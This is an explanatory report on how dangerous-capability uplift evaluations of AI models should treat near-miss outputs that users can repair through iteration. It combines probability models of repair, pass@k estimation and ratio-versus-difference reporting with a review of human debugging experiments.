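# Measuring dangerous capability uplift when near-miss outputs can be fixed through iteration

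## What uplift evaluations measure and what counts as a near miss

An uplift evaluation estimates how much an AI model adds to what a person could do without it, usually in a field where extra ability could cause mass harm, such as biology, chemistry or computer hacking. AI developers run these evaluations before releasing a model to help decide which safeguards it needs. The results depend heavily on how evaluators treat an output that almost works. Many tests grade such an output as it is, although a person with a real task would usually try to fix it.

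In a harmless example, someone asks a model for a short program that adds up a year of household expenses by month from a spreadsheet. The program stops with an error because the model wrote a column name with a capital letter, while the spreadsheet has it in lower case. A professional programmer given this program reads the error message, changes the letter and has the totals within a minute. Someone who has never programmed doesn't know which part of the message matters, and may paste it back into the chat to ask for a new version or give up.

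First-attempt scoring grades only the first output, with no feedback or retry, so it marks the program as a failure in both cases. A program with one wrong letter gets the same mark as a program that could never have worked. This scoring also leaves out the comparison that uplift requires. Uplift is the gap between what a person manages with the model and what the same kind of person manages without it. The programmer could have written the program herself in half an hour, so the model saved her a little time. The beginner, with a search engine and a free evening, might have got nowhere, or might have found a spreadsheet formula that does the same job. To measure uplift, researchers recruit a control group that attempts the same task with ordinary tools, usually the internet, and no AI model.

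*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains beyond what conventional tools already allow. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term for help to bad actors with harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but in a 2024 document it meant the change in performance from one model version to the next. A gain over an older model, unlike a gain over a search engine, does not bear on what a new user could do that they couldn't do before.

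It is hard to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI in their results and that participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours. Either kind of access makes the control group stronger and the measured uplift smaller. Giving participants very helpful materials can have a similar effect. In one task of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the researchers gave novices the published paper behind the problem, and they acknowledge that this probably left less room for uplift.

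### The repair loop

In that minute, the programmer tried the output, noticed that it failed, found the fault, changed the output and tried again. This repair loop requires four abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others.

If a program that totals a year's figures crashes, the failure is easy to notice. If it runs to the end but silently skips December, only someone with a rough idea of the right total would catch the error. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. The paper reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners.

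Locating the fault that made a procedure fail is often most of the work of fixing it, since a single bad step early on can spoil everything after it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends that trial designers split a long procedure into segments that a participant can attempt separately, partly so that a failure can be traced to one segment.

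A user can easily correct a wrong letter in a near-miss output but may be unable to fix anything larger. Fixing the output can also require judgement about what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to commit to the next step. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints were enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. Users who can supply such hints therefore get more from the same model than those who can't.

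The last step of each iteration is to check the result, which requires something other than the model's own opinion. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) cites earlier work in which prompts such as "Are you sure?" lowered models' accuracy, and other work in which models improved their drafts by criticising them.

The user and the model can divide these abilities between them. The beginner with the expenses program needs only to notice the red text and copy it; the model may then find the fault and rewrite the line. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides modest evidence of this sort of help. In a randomised study, five researchers tried to reproduce the computations in 20 published papers. With an AI agent, they finished sooner and recovered better when they got stuck. But all five were also co-authors of the study, and they had no ground truth to check the reproductions against,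 so the study leaves open whether they reached correct answers.

Every step of the loop depends on a feedback signal, which is whatever shows the user or the model that an attempt failed. In software, the signal is fast and often precise. The expenses program fails within a second, the error message includes the line number, and the user can easily try twenty corrections in an afternoon.

Laboratory feedback is slower and vaguer. In the procedure that Romero-Severson and colleagues used, a common exercise with harmless bacteria, each of the first two days generally ended with an overnight wait, and only the next morning's growth showed whether the day's work had succeeded. Hong and colleagues returned one kind of laboratory result to their participants within 24 hours. At one result a day, the trial's 39 sessions allowed at most a few dozen iterations, each requiring hours of handling. An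 empty dish shows that something went wrong, but not which of the previous day's steps was to blame. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) describes ordinary laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and notes that tests built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss this.

### Near misses and failures of approach

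A near miss, such as the expenses program, is an output that fails as it stands but would work after a limited correction. In a failure of approach, the plan itself is wrong, so a small correction cannot fix it. If the model had written a program to read a kind of file that the user does not have and cannot obtain, for example, the user would have to start again with a different plan.

Some evaluators already distinguish near misses from outputs with deeper flaws. In its September 2026 system card (the report it publishes with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the AI developer Anthropic describes how experts in biology and chemistry worked with the model on harmful scenarios and rated the feasibility of the results from 0 to 3. A 0 means fundamental errors across several steps. A 1 means a plausible structure with gaps that require substantial outside expertise. A 2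 means a plan with "only narrow gaps", and most near misses fall here. A 3 means a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes.

The top grade mentions an expert because "limited correction" is meaningless without specifying who makes the correction. The programmer could have fixed the expenses program in a minute, but to the beginner working alone it was as useless as a program broken throughout. Anthropic reports the same pattern in its own exercises, where users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while those who did not carried the errors forward.

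*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the Hong trial using the laboratory notebooks of participants who had AI models. It examines one task, in which participants had to choose components and a method on paper before starting any bench work. Sixty people requested materials. The original coding counted 56 of them as requesting the right components, but many had requested right and wrong components together. In their last recorded attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right components with the wrong method. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded.

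Although the trial allowed unlimited attempts, 31 people finished with a plan that could not have worked, however well they carried it out. A trained biologist might have swapped the component and continued, so the same plan would have been a near miss for a biologist. Near misses for the beginners themselves are more likely among the 17 who had a workable plan and still failed, though the notebooks cannot show how close each of them came. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants, which would move some people from the group with unworkable plans into the group with something to repair.

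### What evaluators test, and how many attempts they allow

In the simplest evaluation, a model answers questions on its own and a grader marks the answers, but the model gets no feedback and no chance to correct its errors. A common example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, on which experts average 0.22 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Evaluators may run the questions several times and average the marks, as Anthropic does, but this only reduces the effect of chance on the score.

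Another kind of evaluation gives a model tools, a time limit and a longer task, and lets it act as an agent. A single attempt can then include many repairs, because the agent may run its own code, read the errors and fix them repeatedly. LabBench ran each agent once per task. On a biological design task, Anthropic took eight separate attempts from each model, so no attempt could repair an earlier failed one. On a related prediction task, Anthropic told models to keep improving their work until they were confident that more effort would not help, and then accepted a single submission. Those models could fix any errors they detected themselves, but they never received an outside verdict.

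Anthropic also tested something closer to a full repair loop. In a separate condition of the design task, it gave each model eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, along with their scores and instructions to do better. Claude Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The models in this condition also had twice the text allowance and 24 hours of tool use instead of two, so the gain combines the effects of feedback and extra time.

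The third approach, the uplift trial, compares people who have access to a model with a control group. It comes closest to measuring what matters, which is how much the model helps people. It also usually allows retries, because people retry without being told to. Hong and colleagues set no limit on attempts within their eight weeks, while Romero-Severson and colleagues allowed two attempts. These trials are slow and expensive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable teams. Anthropic states in its system card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

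Evaluators often test a model alone instead of testing people who use it, but *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison of several models in which the model that performed better alone did not always perform better with a user. Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to test the person alone, the model alone and the two together on the same task. They can then tell whether a success came from human judgement and repeated repair or from a nearly complete answer at the start.

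### Errors in both directions

First-attempt scores can understate risk when a model fails a test by one wrong detail that the people evaluators worry about could find and fix. A post on the forum LessWrong, *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, points out that such tests are usually read asymmetrically, with a model that fails considered probably safe and a model that passes considered one that may or may not be dangerous. Near misses weaken the inference from failure to safety.

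The same scores can overstate what a model adds. Experts often write the test questions in their own vocabulary, so a high score shows what the model can tell someone who already knows how to ask. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong results on such tests. In their trial, 4 of 77 people with the models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone. Grading on paper also introduces errors. Anthropic says the scoring in one automated biology test may reject approaches that could work and pass designs that would not.

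Retries also help the control group. In the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, three of the five people with a model finished on the first attempt, as did one of the five without. A second attempt brought the model group's total to four. The paper gives a total of three for the control group but describes only one further success, which would make two. The model group's lead therefore either stayed at two people or fell to one. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the pilot had only ten participants and experts were available to help anyone who was stuck. In a trial of any size, a second attempt widens the measured gap only if it adds more successes in the model group than in the control group.

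## How repair changes measured uplift

An evaluation that stops at the first attempt can miss uplift that would appear after repeated repair, or report uplift that repair would mostly erase. A simple probability model with hypothetical numbers illustrates how.

Suppose that each round of repair turns a failing output into a working one with probability r. A person has to notice the failure, locate the fault and fix it, so r is the product of the probabilities of those three steps. If someone notices half of all failures, locates the fault in one in ten of those, and can fix four in ten of the faults they locate, r is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.02. If an AI model pointed to the right fault every time but gave no other help, r would rise to 0.5 × 1 × 0.4, or 0.20. Further help with fixing could not raise r above 0.5, because the person would still overlook half the failures.

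An output that still fails after n rounds must have failed at the start and then again in every round. The probability of that is (1 − p)(1 − r)ⁿ, so the probability of success within n rounds is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)ⁿ

First-attempt scoring measures p and leaves r out.

### Two opposite errors

In Case A, first attempts understate uplift. People with and without the model have the same 5% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, so an evaluation that stops there finds no uplift. But r is 0.02 without the model and 0.20 with it. After ten rounds, about 22% of the control group has succeeded, compared with 90% of the people with the model, a fourfold difference that comes entirely from repair.

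In Case B, first attempts overstate uplift. The model raises p from 0.05 to 0.20, a fourfold gain, but r is 0.05 in both groups. After ten rounds, about 43% of the control group and 52% of the model group have succeeded. Each group has fixed 40% of its initial failures, but the control group had more to fix, with 95 failures in every 100 people against 80.

The formula also shows that r matters so much when people can keep trying because a difference in r enters the calculation n times, rather than once like a difference in p.

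Published results show both patterns, although they compare AI models with each other rather than people with and without a model. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four rounds of repair on short programming problems. On one set of problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.6% at the first attempt and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.8%, a gap of 8 points that widened to 22 after four rounds, as in Case A. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, found a pattern closer to Case B in six software workflows, where the gap between models was widest before any repair and narrowed with each round. When the task was to translate code between programming languages, one model began near 30% and another near 85%, and repair brought them much closer together. Kiecker and colleagues concluded that the design of the workflow and its feedback influenced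 repair more than the choice of model did. Case B makes a similar assumption by giving both groups the same r.

### Chains of steps

Many real tasks are a series of steps that all have to work. If each of ten independent steps is 90% reliable, the whole chain succeeds 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. If each failed step can be repaired once and the repair works a tenth of the time, each step becomes 91% reliable and the chain succeeds 39% of the time. If the repair works half the time, each step becomes 95% reliable and the chain succeeds 60% of the time, about 1.5 times as often as with the weaker repair. Over thirty steps, the chain succeeds 6% of the time with the weaker repair and 21% with the stronger one, a ratio of about 3.6.

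Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the same reasoning to explain why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord found that results from the research organisation METR roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to complete the task. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. This pattern implies that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success in the METR data fell more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because people correct their mistakes better, though Ord adds that pooling people of different abilities could produce the same curve.

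Risk modellers also treat an attack as a chain of steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of an attack from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. An attempt succeeds only if every step does. Retrying the whole attack counts as another attempt, but the model has no separate term for repairing a step midway, so the experts who supply the probabilities would have to allow for such repairs in their estimates. Murray and colleagues call the approach a first approximation because it ignores partial success, and they note that a method that has worked once may be more likely to work again later in the same attack.

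The ten-step calculation assumes that each failure is visible at the step where it happens. If a person learns of a failure only at the end and can't tell which step went wrong, they can only run the whole chain again. A second full run would raise success from 35% to about 58%, nearly as much as good repair at every step would. It requires no skill at finding faults, but it can take ten more steps of work.

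The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had two open models carry out the same opening steps as part of a shorter or a longer task, and average accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task each time. An evaluator who measures 90% reliability on short tasks may therefore overestimate reliability on long ones. If reliability fell to 87%, the ten-step chain would succeed 25% of the time instead of 35%. Later steps can also undo earlier ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents worked through chains of requests on the same software, and every model's most common first failure was completing the new request but breaking something that had worked before. In most of these cases, the agent broke a feature it had built for an earlier request.

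### Independent retries

Evaluators often allow several tries without allowing any repair. They draw k separate outputs from the model and count the task as solved if at least one works. For a single task this gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.05 and k at 11, pass@k is about 43%. The control group in Case B reached the same figure after one attempt and ten repairs because its r was also 0.05. The repair formula reduces to pass@k when a repair is as likely to succeed as a new attempt.

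In Case B, the people with the model had a p of 0.20 and an r of only 0.05, so they would have done far better to discard each failure and ask for a new answer. Eleven new answers would have given them a 91% chance of at least one success. The uplift shrinks in Case B only if something keeps people from succeeding this way. They may not think of it, the new answers may repeat the old fault, or they may be unable to tell which of the eleven works.

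Models can get stuck on a first answer too. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared fresh attempts with repairs in small coding models. When a model saw its own failed program, it returned a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when it received only the original question again. The smallest models also solved fewer problems when shown their failed programs. Verma points out that feedback looks valuable compared with a single attempt, but can look useless or harmful compared with the same number of attempts without feedback. The choice of comparison also matters in uplift trials. If only the people with the model may retry, the result combines the benefit of the model with the benefit of retrying.

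To estimate pass@k, evaluators normally draw more outputs than they need. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw m outputs, count the c that pass, and work out how often a random selection of k would contain no success:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten outputs work, there are 120 ways to pick three of them, and 56 of those picks contain no working output. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 49%, and Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

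A benchmark's pass@k is an average over problems, and it can hide large differences between them. The Codex model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. If each problem had a 28.8% chance of being solved per sample, ten samples would have solved 97% of them. But the problems varied widely in difficulty. For three that the paper prints, the chance of success per sample was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. More attempts can help a great deal with a problem like the second. They add little for the first, which one sample usually solves, or for the third, unless there are very many of them.

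Chen and colleagues offered repeated sampling as an approximation of how programmers try approaches and fix bugs. The approximation fails when a later attempt uses what an earlier one revealed. The attempts are then no longer independent draws with the same p, so an evaluator can't regroup them into arbitrary sets of k. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that the evaluator has to run the sequence of refined attempts and record whether any succeeded. They warn that pass@k from plain resampling can understate what an attacker could achieve.

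Pass@k can also overstate what a repair loop achieves, as Verma's small models show. In *Mastermind* (2026), attempts at security tasks that learned from failure reached 77%, compared with 63% for independent attempts. In *CUDABeaver* (2026), a test of debugging code for graphics chips, four of seven models did better with repair and two did better with fresh samples. Pass@k is therefore not a safe upper or lower bound on a repair loop's performance.

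### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula keeps r constant, but in practice r tends to fall. Arimbur's results imply that Llama 3.1 8B fixed 25% of its failures in the first round of repair, 8% of the remaining ones in the second, 4% in the third and 3% in the fourth. At a constant 25%, it would have finished at 86% instead of 72%. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) model the decline as exponential, E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E is the effectiveness of attempt t and λ is the decay rate. Most of the models they tested, which are now old, lost 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

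If r halves after every round, Case A ends at about 9% without the model and 38% with it, instead of 22% and 90%. The model still multiplies success by about four, but far fewer people succeed. Case B ends at 14% without the model and 28% with it, so the first-attempt score exaggerates uplift less than it did when r was constant.

r can fall even if nobody is getting worse at repair. Suppose half of all faults have a 40% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The overall repair rate falls from 20% in the first round to 15% in the second and 11% in the third because the easy faults are fixed first, even though no fault has become harder. Zhao makes the same argument about long tasks, where an agent's failure rate may seem to fall as it proceeds only because some tasks are easy and others are hard. The reason r is falling affects what to do next. Adnan and Kuhn found that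 clearing the conversation and starting again can help a model that is stuck, but restarting does not help with a fault that the model cannot fix in any conversation.

Such faults limit the success rate no matter how many rounds people get. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed, 31 of the 48 beginners who failed had an unworkable plan. If the same share of failures in Case A, about 65%, were beyond repair in both groups, the success rate after ten rounds would be 11% without the model and 35% with it. The limit may differ between groups if the model leads more people to a workable plan. An evaluator who counts only first-attempt successes could miss this difference entirely.

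Repairs can also break things that worked. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) examined models that repaired scripts for setting up computer infrastructure. About a quarter of repair rounds made at least one passing check fail, and later rounds reversed only 37% of these regressions. Most models in *SWE-CI* (2026) broke working code in over three quarters of their long software maintenance runs. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes people who had the same problem when they built software with AI.

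The formula assumes that people stop as soon as the output works, but someone who can't recognise success may keep editing and break it. Let b be the chance that a further round breaks a working output. Over many rounds, the share of working outputs then settles at r / (r + b). If b is one in four, a figure loosely based on the infrastructure study, the comparison in Case A after ten rounds is 7% versus 44%. A reliable test of the finished product would remove most of this loss, because people would know when to stop.

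Each round of repair takes time and materials, so some people get only a few. With two rounds, Case A gives 9% in one group and 39% in the other. With none, it gives 5% in both, and the first-attempt score is exactly right. People get no rounds if a failed attempt uses up their only sample or triggers a defence that cannot be reset, as Wei and colleagues note of some computer systems.

A model may change n as well as r, because faster rounds leave time for more of them. If the control group in Case B had time for only five rounds while the group with the model completed ten, their success rates would be 26% and 52%. An evaluator would capture that gain by giving both groups the same number of hours, but would miss it by giving them the same number of rounds.

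### Ratios and differences

So far the word "fourfold" has described a ratio of success rates. The difference between the rates, in percentage points, can tell another story.

| | Rounds of repair | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 | 5% | 5% | 1.0 | 0 |
| | 4 | 12% | 61% | 4.9 | 49 |
| | 10 | 22% | 90% | 4.0 | 67 |
| | 50 | 65% | 100% | 1.5 | 35 |
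| Case B | 0 | 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 15 |
| | 4 | 23% | 35% | 1.5 | 12 |
| | 10 | 43% | 52% | 1.2 | 9 |
| | 50 | 93% | 94% | 1.0 | 1 |

In Case A, the ratio peaks after four rounds, while the difference keeps growing until about the twelfth. An evaluator who allowed ten rounds instead of four could report that uplift had fallen or risen, depending on the measure. With enough rounds, both measures decline because nearly everyone eventually succeeds and the model's advantage becomes speed.

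In Case B, the ratio of success rates falls from 4.0 to 1.2 over ten rounds, but the difference falls only from 15 percentage points to 9. People with the model fail 16% less often than the control group both at the first attempt and after ten rounds. Part of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from the choice to divide one small success rate by another.

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, asks for both the ratio and the difference when an outcome is a plain success or failure. It warns that doctors and patients tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the ratio, and that the difference carries over less well to other populations because it depends on how often the control group has the outcome. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*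 gives the example of a programme that raises the uptake of a malaria test from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is a ratio of 2 but only one extra test for every 10,000 people.

Multiplying the difference in success rates by the number of people who try gives the expected number of additional successes, which is closer to what a risk assessment needs than the ratio of the rates. Even a difference of one success in 10,000 attempts could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying and each success might cause mass harm. A ratio based on very low success rates is also unreliable in a small trial, where one more or one fewer success in the control group can halve or double it.

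The two measures can even rank groups differently by how much a model helps them. If a model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 5% and experts' from 40% to 70%, novices have the larger ratio (5 against 1.75), but experts have the larger difference (30 percentage points against 4). No model could give these experts a ratio above 2.5, since they already succeed 40% of the time. Andersen (2021), in *Absolute vs. relative effects*, shows that this conflict arises whenever a treatment works and the subgroups start from different baselines. Among 28 medical trials with a success-or-failure outcome, Andersen found only one that compared its subgroups on both scales. A claim that AI helps novices more than experts, or the reverse, means little unless the evaluator reports both groups' success rates with and without the model.

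## Experiments on how novices and experts find and fix faults

Since the 1970s, researchers have given people programs with known faults and recorded how they repaired the faults. Most of these experiments predate AI models, so they come close to showing what the control group in an uplift trial could repair. They also test the claim that locating a fault is the hard part of repair, and that novices can usually fix a fault once they have located it. If so, an AI model could help a novice a great deal just by pointing to the right line.

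### One missing line

In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) recorded 16 professional programmers in Brisbane thinking aloud as each repaired a short program. The program was written in the business language COBOL and printed a sales report. Vessey had removed the one line that reset a marker after the report moved on to a new branch or customer. Without that line the program still ran, but from the first such change onwards it repeated identifying numbers that belonged only at the top of each group.

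Vessey gave the programmers the correct printout alongside the faulty one, so they did not have to notice the failure themselves. The researcher also told them whenever a proposed repair was wrong, and they went back to work. With this help, all 16 eventually proposed the right change, though one offered it as one more thing to try, on top of wrong changes that were still in place.

The eight programmers whom Vessey classed as experts took 15 minutes 40 seconds on average, and the eight classed as novices took 28 minutes 3 seconds. This comparison is partly circular, because Vessey classified the programmers afterwards, using the same recordings, by how smoothly they had worked. Those who kept switching activities, rechecking the printouts and jumping around the program counted as novices, and anyone who struggles to find a fault will do more of these things. The programmers' managers had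 also rated them beforehand, mainly by length of experience. Grouping them by these ratings instead shrinks the gap to about three minutes (20:24 against 23:19), and the fastest person had been a working programmer for two weeks.

Uplift trials often define novices by their training, much as the managers did, but training may be a poor predictor of repair skill. In a trial with ten participants, most of those with a natural talent for repair could easily end up in one group by chance. *Implications of Cognitive Psychology for Measuring Job Performance*, a chapter on technical occupations, recommends testing people's strategies and mental models as well as their knowledge of procedures. A short debugging test before an uplift trial would do this and let the researchers balance the groups.

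### Separating the search from the fix

Vessey's timings include the moment when each programmer named the fault, which gives one way to separate locating from fixing. About 83% of the 16 programmers' combined working time came before that moment. Novices took about 11 minutes longer than experts to name the fault, which accounts for nearly all of the 12-minute gap between the groups. After naming it, 13 of the 16 needed less than five minutes to repair the program and satisfy themselves that the repair was right. The time before naming the fault was not all spent searching, though, because some programmers tried wrong repairs first.

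Researchers can also count how many faults people find and how many of those they fix. In *Debugging*, Zander, Simon and colleagues describe an exercise for 21 students on their second programming course, at seven universities in the US and UK. The students first wrote a program for a typical introductory problem, then debugged a version that ran but contained logic errors. According to a companion analysis, they found 70% of the faults and fixed 97% of the ones they found.

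That strongly supports the claim, but the 97% covers only the faults that students found, and the ones they missed may also have been harder to fix. If they were no harder to fix, a helper who pointed out every fault would have raised the share of faults repaired from 68% to 97%, or about 1.4 times. Locating faults was much harder than fixing them, but these students located enough on their own that even perfect help with that step would have had a limited effect. The same help would increase the share repaired by a much larger factor on a task where unaided people find one fault in ten.

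In four earlier experiments, students learning the programming language LISP used various strategies to search for a faulty line. The strategy affected which lines they looked at, but it made little difference to how well they judged and corrected a line once they had settled on it. This suggests that fixing a fault draws on a separate ability that does not depend on how the person found it. The result is consistent with *Debugging From the Student Perspective*, in which students at several institutions reported that finding bugs was harder than fixing them.

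The LISP students knew the language reasonably well, and their errors were mostly slips that they were unlikely to repeat. Anyone can correct a slip once they see it. But when a fault comes from not understanding the subject, a person can look at it and see nothing wrong, or learn that it is wrong and not know what to replace it with. If the beginners in the Hong trial had been told which of their components was wrong, they would still have had to work out which one to use instead.

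The claim therefore holds for small faults in material the person already knows. For such faults, the chance of fixing a located fault, which is the last factor in the repair rate, is close to 1 even for novices. The 0.4 in the earlier hypothetical example suits harder material.

### Wrong fixes and new faults

Five of Vessey's 16 programmers made wrong changes, eight in total. Vessey had classed all five as novices, and the managers had classed four of them as novices too, so this difference between the groups depends less on how the programmers were sorted than the difference in speed does. Two of the five used what Vessey calls a "shotgun" approach, repeatedly changing the program in the hope of getting it right and leaving the researcher to accept or reject each attempt.

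The approach worked because the researcher answered at once and was always right. Someone working alone on a program that gives wrong totals without an error message gets no such feedback, and may stop at a version that is still broken.

Zander and colleagues also found that students with poor strategies sometimes introduced new bugs. This may be partly because they were used to leaving failed fixes in place. *Common sense computing (episode 4)* asked students about troubleshooting before they had any programming lessons, and found that their everyday experience rarely required them to undo an attempted fix. A new bulb that doesn't fix a dead lamp can stay in, but a failed fix left in a program can become a second fault, and it makes the next test harder to interpret. The programmer who proposed the right COBOL change on top of several wrong ones had also left failed fixes in place.

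### Hypotheses and mental models

Spörer and Michaeli (2025), in *Investigating Debugging Processes*, reduce the many published descriptions of good debugging to four steps: observe the failure, form a hypothesis about its cause, test the hypothesis, then fix the fault and check the result. Michaeli and Romeike (2019) list experts' better hypotheses, which bear on the second step, among the main results of three studies of experts and novices, by Vessey, by Gugerty and Olson, and by Nanja and Cook. They also report that experts get an overview of a program much faster than novices.

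In Vessey's own results, by contrast, experts did not make better first guesses than novices, or more of them, but they gave up wrong guesses more readily. The programmers stated 19 hypotheses between them, and only one person, an expert, named the marker that was at fault. Four programmers, all novices, settled on a cause early and were so sure of it that they either didn't learn how the program worked or didn't check their proposed change against it. Some of them overlooked signs that they were wrong.

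In nine of the 19 hypotheses, the program was failing to clear the output line before printing the next one. That would have made the first part of the report wrong too, but it was correct. In another five, the program was failing to update the number it used to detect a new branch or customer, which would have filled the report with spurious totals. The printout that the programmers already had therefore contradicted 14 of the 19 hypotheses. Vessey observes that people tended to search for a statement they believed was missing, without asking what the output would look like if it were missing.

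To ask that question, a person needs a model of how the whole program works. Experts build one partly by chunking, which means treating a group of lines as a single unit with a known purpose. The *Extended Online Appendix* to a review of research on how people understand programs lists many experiments on this. In several, people memorised programs with the lines in normal or scrambled order. Experts organised what they remembered by what the code did, while novices relied more on its surface form. In others, by Weiser, experienced programmers found bugs and then tried to recognise fragments of the programs. The results indicate that, while debugging, they had mentally grouped the statements relevant to the bug into a "slice", even though those statements can be scattered across the program.

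The same appendix describes an experiment by Littman and colleagues in which experienced programmers had to modify an unfamiliar program. Those who systematically traced how data moved through it learned how its parts affected one another, while those who read only the parts they thought they needed learned what the parts were but not how they interacted. Lacking this knowledge slowed one of Vessey's novices. He found the fault in 13 and a half minutes, sooner than several of the experts, but spent another 25 minutes checking because he did not yet understand the program well enough to confirm his answer.

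*A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging*, by Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly, followed three students closely and found similar results. Understanding the program and gathering evidence helped the students, while being imprecise and not following ideas through hindered them. Three students are too few to show how common these patterns are.

When practitioners debugged real faults in established software, their explanations of a fault typically covered several functions (the named blocks that make up a program), but their corrections tended to be local. An evaluator who sees that an output is one line away from working may therefore underestimate how much a person must understand to find that line.

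### Repairing someone else's work

People debugging someone else's program first have to work out what each part was meant to do, which they already know when the program is their own. Spörer and Michaeli note that most of the standard accounts of debugging omit this step. The LISP students also searched differently in their own programs than in other people's. Of the 36 studies of students that Spörer and Michaeli reviewed, 17 used the students' own code and 17 used code by others.

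The second group is the better guide to AI output, because users didn't produce that output themselves. Vessey's experiment belongs in this group too, since none of the 16 programmers had written the sales program. But a person who asks a model for a program knows what it is for and can ask the model to explain any part of it, whereas Vessey's programmers had to work from the listing and its comments, some input data and the two printouts.

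The *Extended Online Appendix* includes experiments by Wiedenbeck on "beacons", recognisable features that usually signal what a piece of code does. Beacons helped programmers understand code faster, and advanced programmers made better use of them than novices, but a false beacon tended to mislead people about what the program did. Fluent, conventional-looking AI output that contains an error could have the same effect, although these experiments did not involve AI.

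### General method or specific knowledge

Research on maintenance technicians suggests that good debugging takes more than a general method, so a short course or a checklist may not be enough to turn a novice into a competent repairer. *Training of systematic diagnosis* describes two studies aimed at improving naval training. In the first, novices had trouble recalling relevant technical knowledge when they needed it, such as when thinking of possible causes. They also lost track of where they were in the diagnosis and what to do next. In the second, a computer system gave technicians guidance on strategy, but it was not effective, possibly because they lacked the basic skills to act on it.

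*Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training* (Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo, 2000) describes a new course based on two observational studies of troubleshooting in its natural setting. The course teaches a method called structured troubleshooting, which combines a general strategy that suits any equipment with a breakdown of the particular system into its functions at several levels. A technician might first establish whether the power supply or the receiver has failed, then look for the fault among the parts of whichever one failed. Technicians who learned this method solved twice as many malfunctions as those with traditional training, and took less time. Instructors could also shorten the traditional course by a third without any loss of troubleshooting performance.

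This is a large effect for a change in teaching. But the course taught strategy and system knowledge together, so the doubling cannot be credited to either alone. The failed guidance system is a reason to doubt that strategy would have achieved it without system knowledge.

Programming studies also mostly suggest that finding and fixing faults depends on specific knowledge. The results of one comparison of experienced and inexperienced programmers are consistent with the idea that experts have no better general strategy, only specific and sometimes idiosyncratic knowledge. The inexperienced programmers lacked that knowledge, and some also had a defective strategy. When people with varying experience spent 20 minutes debugging in an unfamiliar statistical system, their experience affected how they read the code, but those who knew more about the subject behind a particular bug tended to succeed.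 Vessey emphasizes approach, but deliberately chose a simple sales report so that knowledge of the application would not vary, so the experiment cannot show how much such knowledge helps.

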